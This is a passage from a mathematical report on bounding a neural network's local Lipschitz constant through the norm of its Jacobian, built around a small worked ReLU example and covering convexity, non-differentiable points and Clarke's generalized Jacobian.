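# Bounding a neural network's local Lipschitz constant through the norm of its Jacobian

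## What are a local Lipschitz constant and an operator norm?

The local Lipschitz constant of a neural network is the largest factor by which the network can magnify the distance between two inputs in a chosen region. The region might contain every image that differs from a given photograph by at most one grey level per pixel, or every reading that a sensor could give within its rated error. If the constant is 3 and two inputs in the region are 0.01 apart, their outputs are at most 0.03 apart.

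Lipschitz constants matter in practice because trained networks can be very sensitive to changes in their inputs. Avant and Morgansen (2021), in *Analytical bounds on the local Lipschitz constants of ReLU networks*, note that tiny input changes can greatly alter a network's output, and that engineers are nevertheless building such networks into self-driving cars. Small changes that make a classifier err are called adversarial examples. A Lipschitz constant limits how much any input change of a given size can affect the output, whether or not an adversary chose it. That limit can be used to calculate a certified radius, a distance within which no input change alters the predicted class.

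The definition compares every pair of points in the region, of which there are infinitely many. Most methods therefore work instead with the matrix of the network's derivatives at each point and a measure of how much that matrix can stretch a vector.

### A network and its Jacobian

A feedforward network sends its input through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the incoming vector by a weight matrix, adds a fixed vector (the bias) and applies a nonlinear activation function to every entry; the last layer usually omits the activation. With a single hidden layer the whole network is

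f(x) = W₂ σ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂,

where σ is the activation. The most common choice in this literature is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(t) = max(0, t), which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. A ReLU neuron is on when its input is positive and off when its input is negative.

The following network has two inputs, three hidden neurons and two outputs, and it will serve as the example throughout:

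h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₃ = ReLU(x₁ − 2)

y₁ = h₁ − h₂ + 2h₃, y₂ = h₁ + h₂

The region of interest is the box [−1, 1]², where both inputs lie between −1 and 1. At the point (0.5, 0.25), the three neurons receive 0.75, 0.25 and −1.5, so the first two are on, the third is off, and the hidden values are 0.75, 0.25 and 0. The output is y = (0.5, 1).

The Jacobian J(x) is the matrix of partial derivatives of all outputs with respect to all inputs at the point x, with one row per output and one column per input. Multiplying it by a direction v gives the directional derivative, the rate at which the output changes when the input moves from x along v. For a network with one hidden layer the chain rule gives

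J(x) = W₂ D(x) W₁,

where D(x) is a diagonal matrix that holds the slope of each activation at x. For ReLU these slopes are 1 for a neuron that is on and 0 for one that is off. At (0.5, 0.25) the diagonal is (1, 1, 0) and the third neuron drops out. Close to that point y₁ is (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₂, and y₂ is (x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₁. The Jacobian there has rows (0, 2) and (2, 0).

ReLU has a kink at zero, where its slope is undefined. The example network has no Jacobian at (0.5, 0.5), for instance, because the second neuron receives 0 there. Such points need separate treatment, so for now we discuss the Jacobian only at points where it exists.

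### Norms of vectors and matrices

"How far" depends on how one measures distance. For a vector v with d entries and a number p ≥ 1, the p-norm is

‖v‖ₚ = (|v₁|ᵖ + … + |v_d|ᵖ)^(1/p).

The 1-norm is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries, the 2-norm is its ordinary length, and the ∞-norm, the limit of the p-norm as p grows, is the largest absolute value. Work on adversarial inputs mostly uses the ∞-norm for the input, because a bound of ε in that norm lets every pixel change by up to ε independently of the others. The example network uses the ∞-norm for both the input and the output.

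Each norm has a dual norm, whose value for a vector w is the largest value of w·v over all vectors v with norm 1. *What Is a Vector Norm?* (2021) shows that the dual of the p-norm is the q-norm with 1/p + 1/q = 1. So the 1-norm and the ∞-norm are dual to each other, and the 2-norm is its own dual. Hölder's inequality, |w·v| ≤ ‖w‖_q ‖v‖ₚ, follows. For a network with a single output, the Jacobian is a single row, the gradient. If each input can change by at most a small ε, the output changes by about ε times the 1-norm of the gradient in the worst case.

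One can convert between norms, at a price. In d dimensions

‖v‖_∞ ≤ ‖v‖₂ ≤ √d ‖v‖_∞ and ‖v‖₂ ≤ ‖v‖₁ ≤ √d ‖v‖₂.

If an output changes by at most L per unit of 2-norm input change, it changes by at most √d·L per unit of ∞-norm change, where d is the number of input entries. For a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels, d is 784 and the factor is 28. The conversion uses the inequality ‖x‖₂ ≤ √d·‖x‖∞, which is an equality when all entries of x have the same absolute value. But a particular network may be less sensitive to changes in those directions, and then the converted bound is far too large. It is usually better to compute the bound in the norm of interest from the start.

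The operator norm of a matrix A from p to q is the largest q-norm that A gives to a vector of p-norm 1:

‖A‖ₚ→q = max { ‖Av‖_q : ‖v‖ₚ = 1 }.

Three cases have well-known recipes:

- The 1→1 norm is the largest absolute column sum. A vector of 1-norm 1 only blends the columns of A, with signs and with weights that add up to 1, and no such blend has a larger 1-norm than the largest column.
- The ∞→∞ norm is the largest absolute row sum. Each entry of Av is a row times v, and the worst v takes the values +1 and −1 so as to match the signs in one row.
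- The 2→2 norm, or spectral norm, is the largest singular value, which is the square root of the largest eigenvalue of AᵀA. Geometrically, A maps the unit sphere to an ellipsoid (possibly a flattened one), and the norm is the length of its longest half-axis.

The first two recipes imply that transposing a matrix swaps its 1→1 and ∞→∞ norms. This is one case of a general identity, ‖A‖ₚ→q = ‖Aᵀ‖_q*→p*, where the stars mark the dual exponents. The Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries, is not an operator norm. *What Is a Matrix Norm?* (2021) points out that the n-by-n identity matrix has Frobenius norm √n, although that matrix leaves every vector unchanged.

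*A top nine list* (Lewis, 2023) proves formulas for the operator norm under all nine combinations of the 1-, 2- and ∞-norms. The formulas give the following values for the example network's output weight matrix W₂, which has rows (1, −1, 2) and (1, 1, 0).

| Input norm | Output in 1-norm | Output in 2-norm | Output in ∞-norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1-norm | 2 (largest column 1-norm) | 2 (largest column 2-norm) | 2 (largest entry) |
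| 2-norm | 2.83 (sign search) | 2.45 (largest singular value) | 2.45 (largest row 2-norm) |
| ∞-norm | 4 (sign search) | 4 (sign search) | 4 (largest row 1-norm) |

One matrix thus has norms from 2 to 4, and a Lipschitz constant quoted without its norms means little.

The three entries marked "sign search" take the most computation. For the ∞→1 norm, the vectors with ∞-norm at most 1 fill a cube, whose corners are the vectors with every entry equal to +1 or −1. Every point of the cube is a weighted average of the corners, and the output's 1-norm at such an average can't exceed its largest value at the corners, so it is enough to check the corners. There are eight corners for W₂, which takes three inputs, and 2⁷⁸⁴ for a matrix that takes 784 inputs.

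A fundamentally better method is unlikely. Rohn proved in 2000 that computing the ∞→1 norm is NP-hard, so a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for a huge class of problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. *Approximating q → p Norms of Non-Negative Matrices in Nearly-Linear Time* (2025) cites Steinberg's more general result that computing the norm is NP-hard whenever the output exponent is smaller than the input exponent, which covers all three sign searches in the table. When the two exponents are equal, the norm is easy to compute only for 1, 2 and ∞, according to *Matrix P-norms are NP-hard to approximate if p ≠ 1,2,∞* (2009).

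The ∞→1 norm can still be approximated. Jordan and Dimakis (2021) need this norm for networks that output whole images. In *Provable Lipschitz Certification for Generative Models*, they cite a semidefinite programming method (a form of convex optimization) that comes within a factor of 1.783 of the true value, though it can be slow.

The operator norm of a matrix product is also at most the product of the operator norms: ‖AB‖ₚ→q ≤ ‖A‖ᵣ→q ‖B‖ₚ→ᵣ for any intermediate norm r. This holds because B stretches a vector by a factor of at most ‖B‖ₚ→ᵣ, and A then stretches the result by a factor of at most ‖A‖ᵣ→q.

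### The constant and its near-namesakes

For a network f and a region X, the local Lipschitz constant is

L(f, X) = sup ‖f(x) − f(y)‖_q / ‖x − y‖ₚ over all pairs x ≠ y in X.

The supremum, "sup", is the smallest number that none of these ratios exceeds. *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU networks* (Jordan and Dimakis, 2020) defines the constant for open regions, which exclude their boundaries. For a closed box such as [−1, 1]², the value is the same with or without the boundary, because the network is continuous.

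Each pair of inputs gives one ratio. In the example network, (0.5, 0.25) maps to (0.5, 1) and (−0.5, 0.25) maps to (0, 0). The inputs are 1 apart in the ∞-norm and so are the outputs, so the ratio is 1. The pair (0.5, 0.25) and (0.6, 0.25) gives a ratio of 2, because the second point maps to (0.5, 1.2) and an input change of 0.1 therefore produces an output change of 0.2. The constant on the box is therefore at least 2, but we can't determine how much larger it might be from any finite list of pairs.

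Several other quantities go by nearly the same name.

The *global* Lipschitz constant takes the supremum over all possible inputs. It is never smaller than a local one, since a larger region only adds pairs. In the example, the points (3, 0) and (4, 1), both far outside the box, map to (2, 6) and (6, 8), a ratio of 4. The third neuron is on at both points but off throughout the box, where x₁ − 2 is at most −1. For some networks, no global constant exists. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) discusses dot-product self-attention, the operation at the core of large language models. The sensitivity of self-attention grows with the size of the input, so it has a finite Lipschitz constant on any bounded region but not over all inputs.

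The constant *at a single point* is the limit of the constant over a region as the region shrinks to that point. Where the Jacobian exists and is continuous nearby, this limit equals the Jacobian's operator norm at the point. The norm is easy to compute, but it doesn't bound the network's sensitivity at points further away. At (−0.5, 0), all three neurons of the example network are off and the Jacobian is the zero matrix, but the output changes elsewhere in the box. Avant and Morgansen therefore treat the Jacobian at one input as a local estimate of sensitivity that generally provides no guarantee.

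Their own definition instead fixes one nominal input x₀ and lets only the other point vary over the region. For a single ReLU, they derive the exact value, which is the change in output divided by the change in input between x₀ and the largest permitted input. With x₀ = −1 and inputs from −2 to 1, the output rises from 0 to 1 while the input rises by 2, so the constant is 1/2. Over all pairs in the same interval, the constant is 1, because the output and input both rise by 1 between the points 0 and 1. The version with x₀ fixed is enough when the question concerns one particular image and its neighbours, and it can be markedly smaller, but it does not limit the distance between the outputs of two arbitrary points in the region. An upper bound on the all-pairs constant covers both uses, provided x₀ lies in the region.

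Textbooks call a function *locally Lipschitz* if every point has a neighbourhood on which some finite Lipschitz constant works. This is a yes-or-no property rather than a number. The function x² is locally Lipschitz, even though no finite constant works on the whole real line. Its smallest constant is 2 on [−1, 1] and 200 on [−100, 100].

A published value may be the true constant, an upper bound on it, or an estimate. Some authors call any L that satisfies the inequality a "Lipschitz constant". This report follows Avant and Morgansen, who use the term only for the smallest such L and call anything larger an upper bound. The simplest upper bound is the layer-product bound, which multiplies the operator norms of all the weight matrices and holds on every region when each activation has slope at most 1.

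Estimates come from a search. The largest ratio in a sample of pairs, like the 2 found above, cannot exceed the true constant. Jordan and Dimakis class two well-known methods as heuristics, meaning that their estimates are unproven. CLEVER combines random samples with extreme-value theory, and SeqLip searches greedily through combinations of on and off neurons. Such estimates are useful for comparing networks or checking whether an upper bound is very loose, but they cannot support a guarantee. If the true constant is 8 and a search finds 5, anyone who relies on the 5 will declare a distance safe that is 1.6 times as long as 8 would justify.

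## Why does the largest Jacobian norm on a convex region bound the Lipschitz constant?

A finite sample of input pairs can only give a lower bound on the local Lipschitz constant, but the Jacobian gives an upper bound. As the input moves along a straight line between two points, the output changes at a rate no greater than the Jacobian's norm at each point on the line. If the line stays inside the region, the total change in the output is therefore at most the largest Jacobian norm in the region times the distance between the two points. This result is called the mean value inequality.

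### The mean value inequality

Let X be a convex region, which means that X contains the whole straight segment between any two of its points. Boxes and balls are convex. Let f be continuously differentiable, so that its Jacobian exists at every point of X and varies continuously from point to point. Networks with smooth activations such as tanh meet this condition. Write M for the supremum of ‖J(z)‖ₚ→q over all z in X. Then for every x and y in X,

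‖f(y) − f(x)‖_q ≤ M ‖y − x‖ₚ.

The proof takes five steps.

1. Join the two points by the segment z(t) = x + t(y − x), with t running from 0 to 1. Because X is convex, every z(t) lies in X.
2. By the chain rule, the output changes along the segment at the rate J(z(t))(y − x), the directional derivative along y − x.
3. Apply the fundamental theorem of calculus to each output separately. The total change is f(y) − f(x) = ∫₀¹ J(z(t))(y − x) dt.
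4. The norm of an integral is at most the integral of the norm. An integral is a limit of sums, and the triangle inequality holds for every such sum. Hence ‖f(y) − f(x)‖_q ≤ ∫₀¹ ‖J(z(t))(y − x)‖_q dt.
5. By the definition of the operator norm, the integrand is at most ‖J(z(t))‖ₚ→q ‖y − x‖ₚ, which is at most M ‖y − x‖ₚ. The interval has length 1, so the integral is at most M ‖y − x‖ₚ too.

For a particular pair of points, the inequality can be very loose. Step 4 is loose when the output moves one way and then back. Step 5 is loose when y − x is not the direction that the Jacobian stretches most, or when the Jacobian's norm is below M along much of the segment. The first half of step 5 gives a slightly better bound, which uses the average Jacobian norm along the segment instead of the maximum.

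### Why there is no mean value equality for vectors

If a differentiable function has one input and one output, its slope somewhere between two points equals its average slope between them. This is the mean value theorem. For example, a car that averages 60 km/h must be travelling at exactly 60 km/h at some moment. The theorem can fail for functions with two or more outputs. Take f(t) = (cos t, sin t), which travels once around the unit circle as t goes from 0 to 2π. It starts and ends at the same point, so its average rate of change is the zero vector, but its derivative (−sin t, cos t) has length 1 at every t. Between the endpoints, the cosine has zero slope at t = π and the sine has zero slope at t = π/2 and 3π/2, so the two slopes are never zero at the same t.

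One can still use the scalar theorem by looking at the output through a single number. For any output difference w there is a vector c of dual norm 1 with c·w = ‖w‖_q. Choose c in this way for w = f(y) − f(x) and define h(t) = c·f(x + t(y − x)), an ordinary function of one variable. The mean value theorem supplies a point z on the segment with

‖f(y) − f(x)‖_q = h(1) − h(0) = c·J(z)(y − x) ≤ ‖J(z)(y − x)‖_q ≤ ‖J(z)‖ₚ→q ‖y − x‖ₚ,

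where the first inequality is Hölder's. When the output norm is the ∞-norm, c merely picks out the output that changes most, with its sign. On the full turn around the circle, where w is zero, any c of dual norm 1 will do. With c = (1, 0) the theorem finds the point t = π, at which the derivative is vertical and c·f′(t) is therefore zero.

This second proof only requires the Jacobian to exist along the segment, not to be continuous. Jordan and Dimakis also use dual vectors to reduce the vector case to the scalar case. They then integrate h′ instead of applying the mean value theorem, because a ReLU network may have kinks on the segment where h′ may not exist, and leaving out a few points doesn't change an integral.

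### When the bound is exact

So far M could be much larger than the local Lipschitz constant L(f, X). On an open convex set the two are equal. To see this, take any point z in X and a worst direction v, with ‖v‖ₚ = 1 and ‖J(z)v‖_q = ‖J(z)‖ₚ→q. Since X is open, z + tv stays in X for all small enough t > 0, and the pair z, z + tv has the ratio

‖f(z + tv) − f(z)‖_q / t.

As t shrinks, this ratio tends to ‖J(z)v‖_q, by the definition of the directional derivative. The Lipschitz constant is at least as large as every such ratio, so it is at least ‖J(z)‖ₚ→q. This holds for every z in X, so L(f, X) ≥ M. The mean value inequality gives the reverse bound, L(f, X) ≤ M.

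The map from an angle t to the point (cos t, sin t) on the unit circle has a derivative of length 1 everywhere, and its Lipschitz constant is also 1. The ratio of output distance to input distance is 0 for angles a full turn apart, 2/π (about 0.64) for angles half a turn apart, and about 0.9996 for angles 0.1 radians apart. The ratio approaches 1 as the angles get closer, but no pair of distinct angles reaches it.

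Nair (2025), in *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz*, applies the equality to the whole input space to find the Lipschitz constant of softmax, the function that turns a list of scores into probabilities. Nair shows that the supremum of the Jacobian's p→p norm is 1/2 for every p ≥ 1, whereas many earlier papers had taken the constant to be 1. To check the value numerically, Nair starts from ten scores, two of them 0 and eight of them −20, and takes a step of size 0.0001 along the Jacobian's leading eigenvector, the direction in which the output changes fastest. The ratio of output change to input change is about 0.49999995.

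### What goes wrong without convexity

Consider the function

f(x) = ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x − 1),

a network with one input and two hidden neurons. It equals 0 up to x = −1, climbs with slope 1 to the value 2 at x = 1, and stays there. Let the region be the two open intervals (−2, −1) and (1, 2) together. The derivative is 0 at every point of this region, so M = 0. But a point just below −1 and a point just above 1 are about 2 apart, and so are their outputs. The Lipschitz constant is 1. The segment between the two points crosses the gap, where all the climbing happens, and M takes no account of the gap.

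The bound can fail in the same way on a connected region. One example is the flat ring of points whose distance r from the origin is between 1 and 2, cut along the negative horizontal axis. On this slit ring, let f be the angle of a point, measured from −π just below the slit to π just above it. The gradient of f has 2-norm 1/r, which is less than 1 throughout the region. Two points facing each other across the slit can be arbitrarily close, while their angles differ by almost 2π, so the Lipschitz constant is infinite. Widening the slit to a 60-degree wedge makes the constant finite. The closest points on opposite sides of the wedge lie near the inner rim, 1 apart, and their angles differ by 300 degrees, or 5.24 radians. The constant is therefore 5.24, while the gradient bound is still 1.

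At least three papers omit the convexity condition. Jordan and Dimakis state that the local Lipschitz constant equals the largest norm of the generalized Jacobian (which extends the Jacobian to kinks) for any function that is Lipschitz on an open set. The two-interval example meets their conditions, but its generalized Jacobian is 0 throughout the region while its Lipschitz constant is positive. Their proof takes two points in the set and bounds the derivative along the segment between them by the largest directional derivative in the set, which is valid only if the segment stays inside the set. Their later paper on generative models also gives the formula for open sets without requiring convexity, and *ExLipBaB* (2026), which presents an exact algorithm for piecewise-linear networks, restates the theorem in that form.

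The error has had little practical effect. Jordan and Dimakis run their algorithm on bounded polytopes, which are convex, so the error doesn't affect their computed values. But someone who applied the theorem as printed to a region made of separate parts could get a bound that is too small and so certify unsafe inputs as safe. Only L(f, X) ≥ M holds on every open set, and a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant can't guarantee safety.

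*Sparse Polynomial Optimization* (2022) assumes a convex input set in its theorem that the supremum of the gradient's dual norm is a Lipschitz constant. Luo and colleagues explain that convexity matters because it keeps the points supplied by the mean value theorem inside the domain. *Extreme non-differentiability of typical Lipschitz mappings* (2025), a paper in pure analysis, has a derivative bound of 1 on an open set that may not be convex, so it concludes only that the function is 1-Lipschitz on each ball inside the set.

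### Remedies for non-convex regions

The simplest remedy is to compute M over the convex hull of the region, the smallest convex set that contains it. For the two intervals the hull is (−2, 2), the largest slope there is 1, and the bound is exact. This is always possible for a network, since a network is defined for every input. The price is that the hull may contain steep places that have no bearing on the region. The network

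g(x) = 10 · [ReLU(x + 1) − 2 ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1)]

is a tent that rises from 0 at x = −1 to 10 at x = 0 and falls back to 0 at x = 1. On the same two intervals g is always 0, so its constant is 0, but the hull gives a bound of 10.

The other remedy keeps to the region and pays for the detours. Suppose that a path inside X joins any two points x and y and that its length, measured in the input norm, is at most C times their distance. Then steps 2 to 5 of the proof work along the path, with the path's velocity in place of y − x, and they give

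L(f, X) ≤ C · M.

On the ring with the 60-degree wedge removed, the worst pair of points lies on the inner rim, on opposite sides of the wedge. The points are only 1 apart, but the shortest path between them runs around the rim and has length 5.24. So C is 5.24 and M is 1, and the corrected bound equals the true constant.

Analysts call a region with a finite C quasiconvex. *Pointwise inequalities for Sobolev functions on generalized cuspidal domains* (2021) cites a theorem which implies that, on a bounded domain, every function with a bounded gradient has a finite Lipschitz constant if and only if the domain is quasiconvex. The slit ring isn't quasiconvex, because the path around the slit stays long however close the two points are. Most regions found in practice are quasiconvex. According to *Global generalized characteristics for the Dirichlet problem for Hamilton-Jacobi equations* (2018),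 a bounded domain is quasiconvex if its boundary is locally the graph of a Lipschitz function. The same paper notes that C can equal 1 only if the domain is convex.

That last fact holds for ordinary Euclidean length, but C can change with the input norm. An example is the L-shaped region formed by removing the upper right quarter of the square [0, 2]². The shortest path within the region between the points (2, 1) and (1, 2) goes through the inner corner (1, 1). The value of C is √2 in the 2-norm and 2 in the ∞-norm. In the 1-norm it is 1, because that norm adds horizontal and vertical distances, so a path that goes left and then up is no longer than the straight one. The plain Jacobian bound is therefore valid on this region for changes measured in the 1-norm, even though the region is not convex.

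### Bounded, closed and flat regions

A smooth network's Jacobian norm is continuous, and a continuous real-valued function on a closed and bounded set attains its maximum. If X is a closed box, M is therefore finite and some input in the box attains it, so one can look for the largest Jacobian norm with an optimizer. The mean value inequality doesn't require X to be closed or bounded.

If the region is unbounded, M may be infinite, as it is for x² on the real line. M may also be finite but not attained at any input. For softmax with three or more scores, Nair proves that in the p-norms with 1 < p < ∞ the Jacobian's norm stays strictly below its supremum of 1/2 at every input. Reaching 1/2 would require two probabilities of exactly 1/2 and the rest exactly 0, but softmax never outputs an exact 0. A numerical search can then only approach the supremum from below.

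The proof that the bound is exact used an open set, so that a short step in any direction stays inside. The bound is also exact for a closed box, because the Jacobian is continuous and so removing the boundary changes neither M nor the Lipschitz constant. *Optimal estimates for the ℓᵖ-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks* (2025) uses this reduction to an open set to treat any convex set with a non-empty interior, for all p and q from 1 to ∞.

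If the region is flat, and so has no interior, the bound still holds but may be larger than the Lipschitz constant. In the example network, only the first hidden neuron is on along the segment from (−0.25, 0.75) to (0, 0.5). Both outputs equal x₁ + x₂, which is 0.5 at every point of the segment, so the Lipschitz constant there is 0. Both rows of the Jacobian are (1, 1), so its ∞→∞ norm is 2. The outputs change at that rate when the input moves in the direction (1, 1), which leads off the segment.

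On a flat set, one should therefore maximize ‖J(z)v‖_q only over unit vectors v that point along the set. This case arises when an attacker can alter only some of the pixels in an image. The Jacobian columns for the fixed pixels then drop out of the calculation, which can lower the bound considerably.

### Cutting a convex region into cells

The Jacobian is often easier to bound on small parts of a region than on all of it at once. Suppose that a convex region X is the union of finitely many closed convex cells, and that f has the Lipschitz constant Lᵢ on the i-th cell. Then the constant on X is the largest of the Lᵢ. The proof again follows the segment between two points of X.

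Take x and y in X. Each cell is convex, so it meets the segment between them in a single interval (or not at all), and that interval includes its endpoints. List the endpoints of all these intervals in order along the segment, together with x and y. This gives points x = p₀, p₁, …, pₖ = y. No interval begins or ends strictly between two neighbouring points of the list, so a cell that contains one point of that stretch contains the whole stretch, including its two ends. The cells cover the segment, so each neighbouring pair shares a cell. With L for the largest Lᵢ,

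‖f(y) − f(x)‖_q ≤ Σ ‖f(pⱼ) − f(pⱼ₋₁)‖_q ≤ L Σ ‖pⱼ − pⱼ₋₁‖ₚ = L ‖y − x‖ₚ.

The last step is an equality because the points lie in order on a straight line, so the distances between consecutive points add up to the distance between the endpoints. Conversely, the constant on X can't be smaller than any Lᵢ, since every pair of points in a cell is also a pair in X.

The number of cells must be finite. An interval is a union of infinitely many single points, each a convex cell with constant 0, yet most functions on an interval are not constant. The convexity of the whole region also matters. In *A pasting lemma for Lipschitz functions*, Kvalheim, Gustafson and Burden (2021) study when a function that is Lipschitz on each of two arbitrary closed and bounded sets must be Lipschitz on their union. If the sets meet, the condition is that a detour from one to the other through their intersection is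 at most K times as long as the direct distance, for some fixed K. The combined Lipschitz constant can then be up to K times the larger of the two sets' constants.

A parabola and its tangent line fail this test. Let f be 0 on the horizontal axis from 0 to 1 and x₁ on the curve x₂ = x₁² above it. The Lipschitz constant of f is at most 1 on each piece. The points (0.01, 0) and (0.01, 0.0001) are 0.0001 apart, but their outputs differ by 0.01, a ratio of 100, and this ratio grows without limit towards the origin. When two convex cells make up a convex region, the segment from a point in one cell to a point in the other passes through their intersection, so K is 1 and the bound does not increase.

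The lemma also applies when one has only an upper bound for each cell, since the largest of these bounds is an upper bound for X. Branch and bound relies on this to refine a bound by splitting the region. *Certified and accurate computation of function space norms of deep neural networks* (Gründler, Maibaum and Petersen, 2026) computes guaranteed bounds for the Jacobian on boxes and subdivides the boxes where the bounds are too wide. It adds up the results to bound integrals over the region, whereas a Lipschitz bound would require taking the maximum.

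For the example network the lemma gives the exact constant on the box [−1, 1]². The third hidden neuron is off throughout. The first two switch on or off at the lines x₁ + x₂ = 0 and x₁ = x₂, the diagonals of the box, which cut it into four triangles. On each triangle the network is affine, so its constant there is the norm of a single matrix:

| Triangle | Neurons that are on | Rows of the Jacobian | ∞→∞ norm |
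|---|---|---|---|
| Right | first and second | (0, 2) and (2, 0) | 2 |
| Top | first | (1, 1) and (1, 1) | 2 |
| Bottom | second | (−1, 1) and (1, −1) | 2 |
| Left | none | (0, 0) and (0, 0) | 0 |

The Lipschitz constant on the box is 2, so no pair of points in the box has a larger ratio than (0.5, 0.25) and (0.6, 0.25), whose ratio is 2. The network has no Jacobian at the kinks along the diagonals, but the lemma requires only a Lipschitz constant on each closed triangle.

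## What replaces the Jacobian where the network is not differentiable?

The mean value inequality assumes that the Jacobian exists at every point of the region, but a ReLU network has no Jacobian at its kinks. In the example network, the kinks inside the box [−1, 1]² are the box's two diagonals. They have no area, so a randomly drawn input almost never lands on one, but a segment between two inputs can lie entirely on one. For example, the input to the second hidden neuron is 0 at every point of the segment from (0.25, 0.25) to (0.75, 0.75). The Jacobian doesn't exist anywhere on that segment, so the proof's integral is undefined, even though the output changes from (0.5, 0.5) to (1.5, 1.5).

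The proof still works at kinks if we replace the Jacobian with one-sided directional derivatives, which exist even there, or with Clarke's generalized Jacobian, which collects the Jacobians of nearby points.

### One-sided directional derivatives

The one-sided directional derivative of f at x along v is

D⁺f(x; v) = lim (f(x + tv) − f(x)) / t as t shrinks to 0 through positive values.

The one-sided directional derivative of ReLU at 0 is 1 along v = 1 and 0 along v = −1. For the example network at (0.5, 0.5), it is (−2, 2) along (1, −1) and (0, 0) along (−1, 1). If the network had a Jacobian there, reversing the direction would only flip the signs.

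In a piecewise-linear network, this limit exists at every point in every direction. Along any ray from x, the output is a piecewise-linear function of t with finitely many breakpoints. It is therefore affine up to the first breakpoint, and the limit is its slope on that stretch.

The bound now follows without an integral. Let X be convex, and let M⁺ be the supremum of ‖D⁺f(z; v)‖_q over all z in X and all v with ‖v‖ₚ = 1. Take x and y in X at distance r, and let v be the unit vector from x towards y. The output along the segment has breakpoints at distances 0 = t₀ < t₁ < … < tₖ = r from x. Between tᵢ and tᵢ₊₁ the output changes at the constant rate D⁺f(x + tᵢv; v), so the norm of its change is at most M⁺(tᵢ₊₁ − tᵢ). By the triangle inequality, ‖f(y) − f(x)‖_q is at most M⁺r.

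*Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018), which introduced the CLEVER estimate, used this argument to cover ReLU networks. Hein and Andriushchenko had proved a robustness guarantee in 2017 for continuously differentiable classifiers, based on the largest gradient norm near an input. Weng and colleagues replaced that norm with the largest one-sided directional derivative of a network with a single output, which for a classifier is the difference between two class scores. Their printed proof has a sign error, because it treats D⁺f(x; −v) as the derivative from the left when it is the negative of that derivative. As printed, their test for a kink would flag every differentiable point with a non-zero slope, but the proof works once the sign is corrected.

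In a piecewise-linear network, kinks do not increase the maximum norm of the directional derivative over an open region. From any point x, a short enough step along a unit vector v stays inside one piece or on its boundary. The network is affine there, so D⁺f(x; v) equals Jv, where J is the piece's Jacobian, and its norm is at most ‖J‖ₚ→q. This justifies the starting point of *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018), which looks for the maximum directional derivative among the gradients of the activation patterns, where a pattern lists which neurons are on and which are off. *RecurJac* (Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh, 2018) also starts from the maximum directional derivative, for a wider range of activation functions.

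### Why the points with a Jacobian are enough

Some networks have kinks but are not piecewise linear, for example when a ReLU layer follows a tanh layer. For these networks, the argument relies on Rademacher's theorem, by which a Lipschitz function on an open set is differentiable except on a set of measure zero (a set with no volume).

Let X be open and convex, let f be Lipschitz on X, and let M be the supremum of ‖J(z)‖ₚ→q over the points of X where the Jacobian exists. Then the local Lipschitz constant of f on X is at most M. The proof takes the segment between two points of X and shifts it slightly, so that the Jacobian exists at almost every point of the shifted segment.

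1. Take x and y in X and shift both by a small vector w perpendicular to y − x. Because X is open, x + w and y + w are still in X, and because X is convex, so is the segment between them.
2. Together the shifted segments fill a tube. By Rademacher's theorem, the points without a Jacobian take up none of the tube's volume. By Fubini's theorem, that volume is the integral over w of the length that such points occupy on each segment. The integral is zero, so this length is zero for almost every w.
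3. On a segment where the length is zero, the integral from the smooth proof makes sense again. A Lipschitz function of one variable is the integral of its derivative, even if the derivative is missing on a set of length zero. Hence ‖f(y + w) − f(x + w)‖_q ≤ M ‖y − x‖ₚ.
4. Let w shrink to zero through such shifts. Since f is continuous, the inequality also holds for x and y themselves.

In the example network, the diagonal segment from (0.25, 0.25) to (0.75, 0.75) lies on the boundary between two affine pieces. It can be shifted down and to the right, where the Jacobian has rows (0, 2) and (2, 0), or up and to the left, where both rows are (1, 1). Both matrices map the direction (1, 1) to (2, 2). They must agree in this direction because the two affine functions are equal along the boundary and so change at the same rate along it.

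The constant is also at least M, by the same short-step argument as for smooth networks, so the two are equal.

Jordan and Dimakis reach the same result through a lemma about directional derivatives, but one step of their proof is not rigorous. They choose a nearby differentiable point that depends on the step length t, then let t shrink as if the point stayed fixed. Shifting the whole segment avoids this problem. *Stochastic Sample Approximations of (Local) Moduli of Continuity* (Nazarov, Gehret and colleagues, 2025) gives another sound proof and also restores the missing convexity condition. The proof replaces the segment with a slightly bent path that crosses the kinks only finitely many times and is longer than the segment by an arbitrarily small amount. It covers "definable" functions, a class that excludes pathological examples and includes nearly all networks used in practice.

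### Clarke's generalized Jacobian

The supremum of the Jacobian norm can be computed from differentiable points alone, but an algorithm that searches for it may still stop at a kink. This is because optimization software works with constraints such as "this neuron's input is at least 0", which allow 0 itself. We therefore need to know which matrices can validly replace the Jacobian at a kink.

Clarke's generalized Jacobian ∂f(x) replaces the ordinary Jacobian at points where the network f is not differentiable. It is the convex hull (the set of all weighted averages) of the limits of convergent sequences of Jacobians, taken at differentiable points that converge to x. Where f is continuously differentiable, ∂f(x) contains only the ordinary Jacobian. For ReLU at 0, the limits are 0 and 1, so the generalized derivative is the interval [0, 1]. *A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis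 of Neural Networks* (2022) describes this interval geometrically as the set of slopes of the lines through the origin that never rise above the graph of ReLU.

At the origin of the example network all four triangles meet. If d₁ and d₂ are the slopes of the first two neurons, the Jacobian has the rows

(d₁ − d₂, d₁ + d₂) and (d₁ + d₂, d₁ − d₂).

On the triangles, the slopes (d₁, d₂) take all four combinations of 0 and 1, and weighted averages of these combinations give every pair with d₁ and d₂ between 0 and 1. The matrix with slopes d₁ and d₂ has ∞→∞ norm 2·max(d₁, d₂). This norm is 1 when both slopes are 1/2, and it never exceeds 2, the largest norm of the Jacobian on any of the triangles.

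Jordan and Dimakis prove that the local Lipschitz constant equals the supremum of ‖G‖ₚ→q over all matrices G in ∂f(x) and all x in X. With the convexity condition added, this holds for every Lipschitz function on an open convex set, for any number of outputs and for any pair of norms. Earlier results covered single-output functions. Given the result for differentiable points, two short steps complete the proof:

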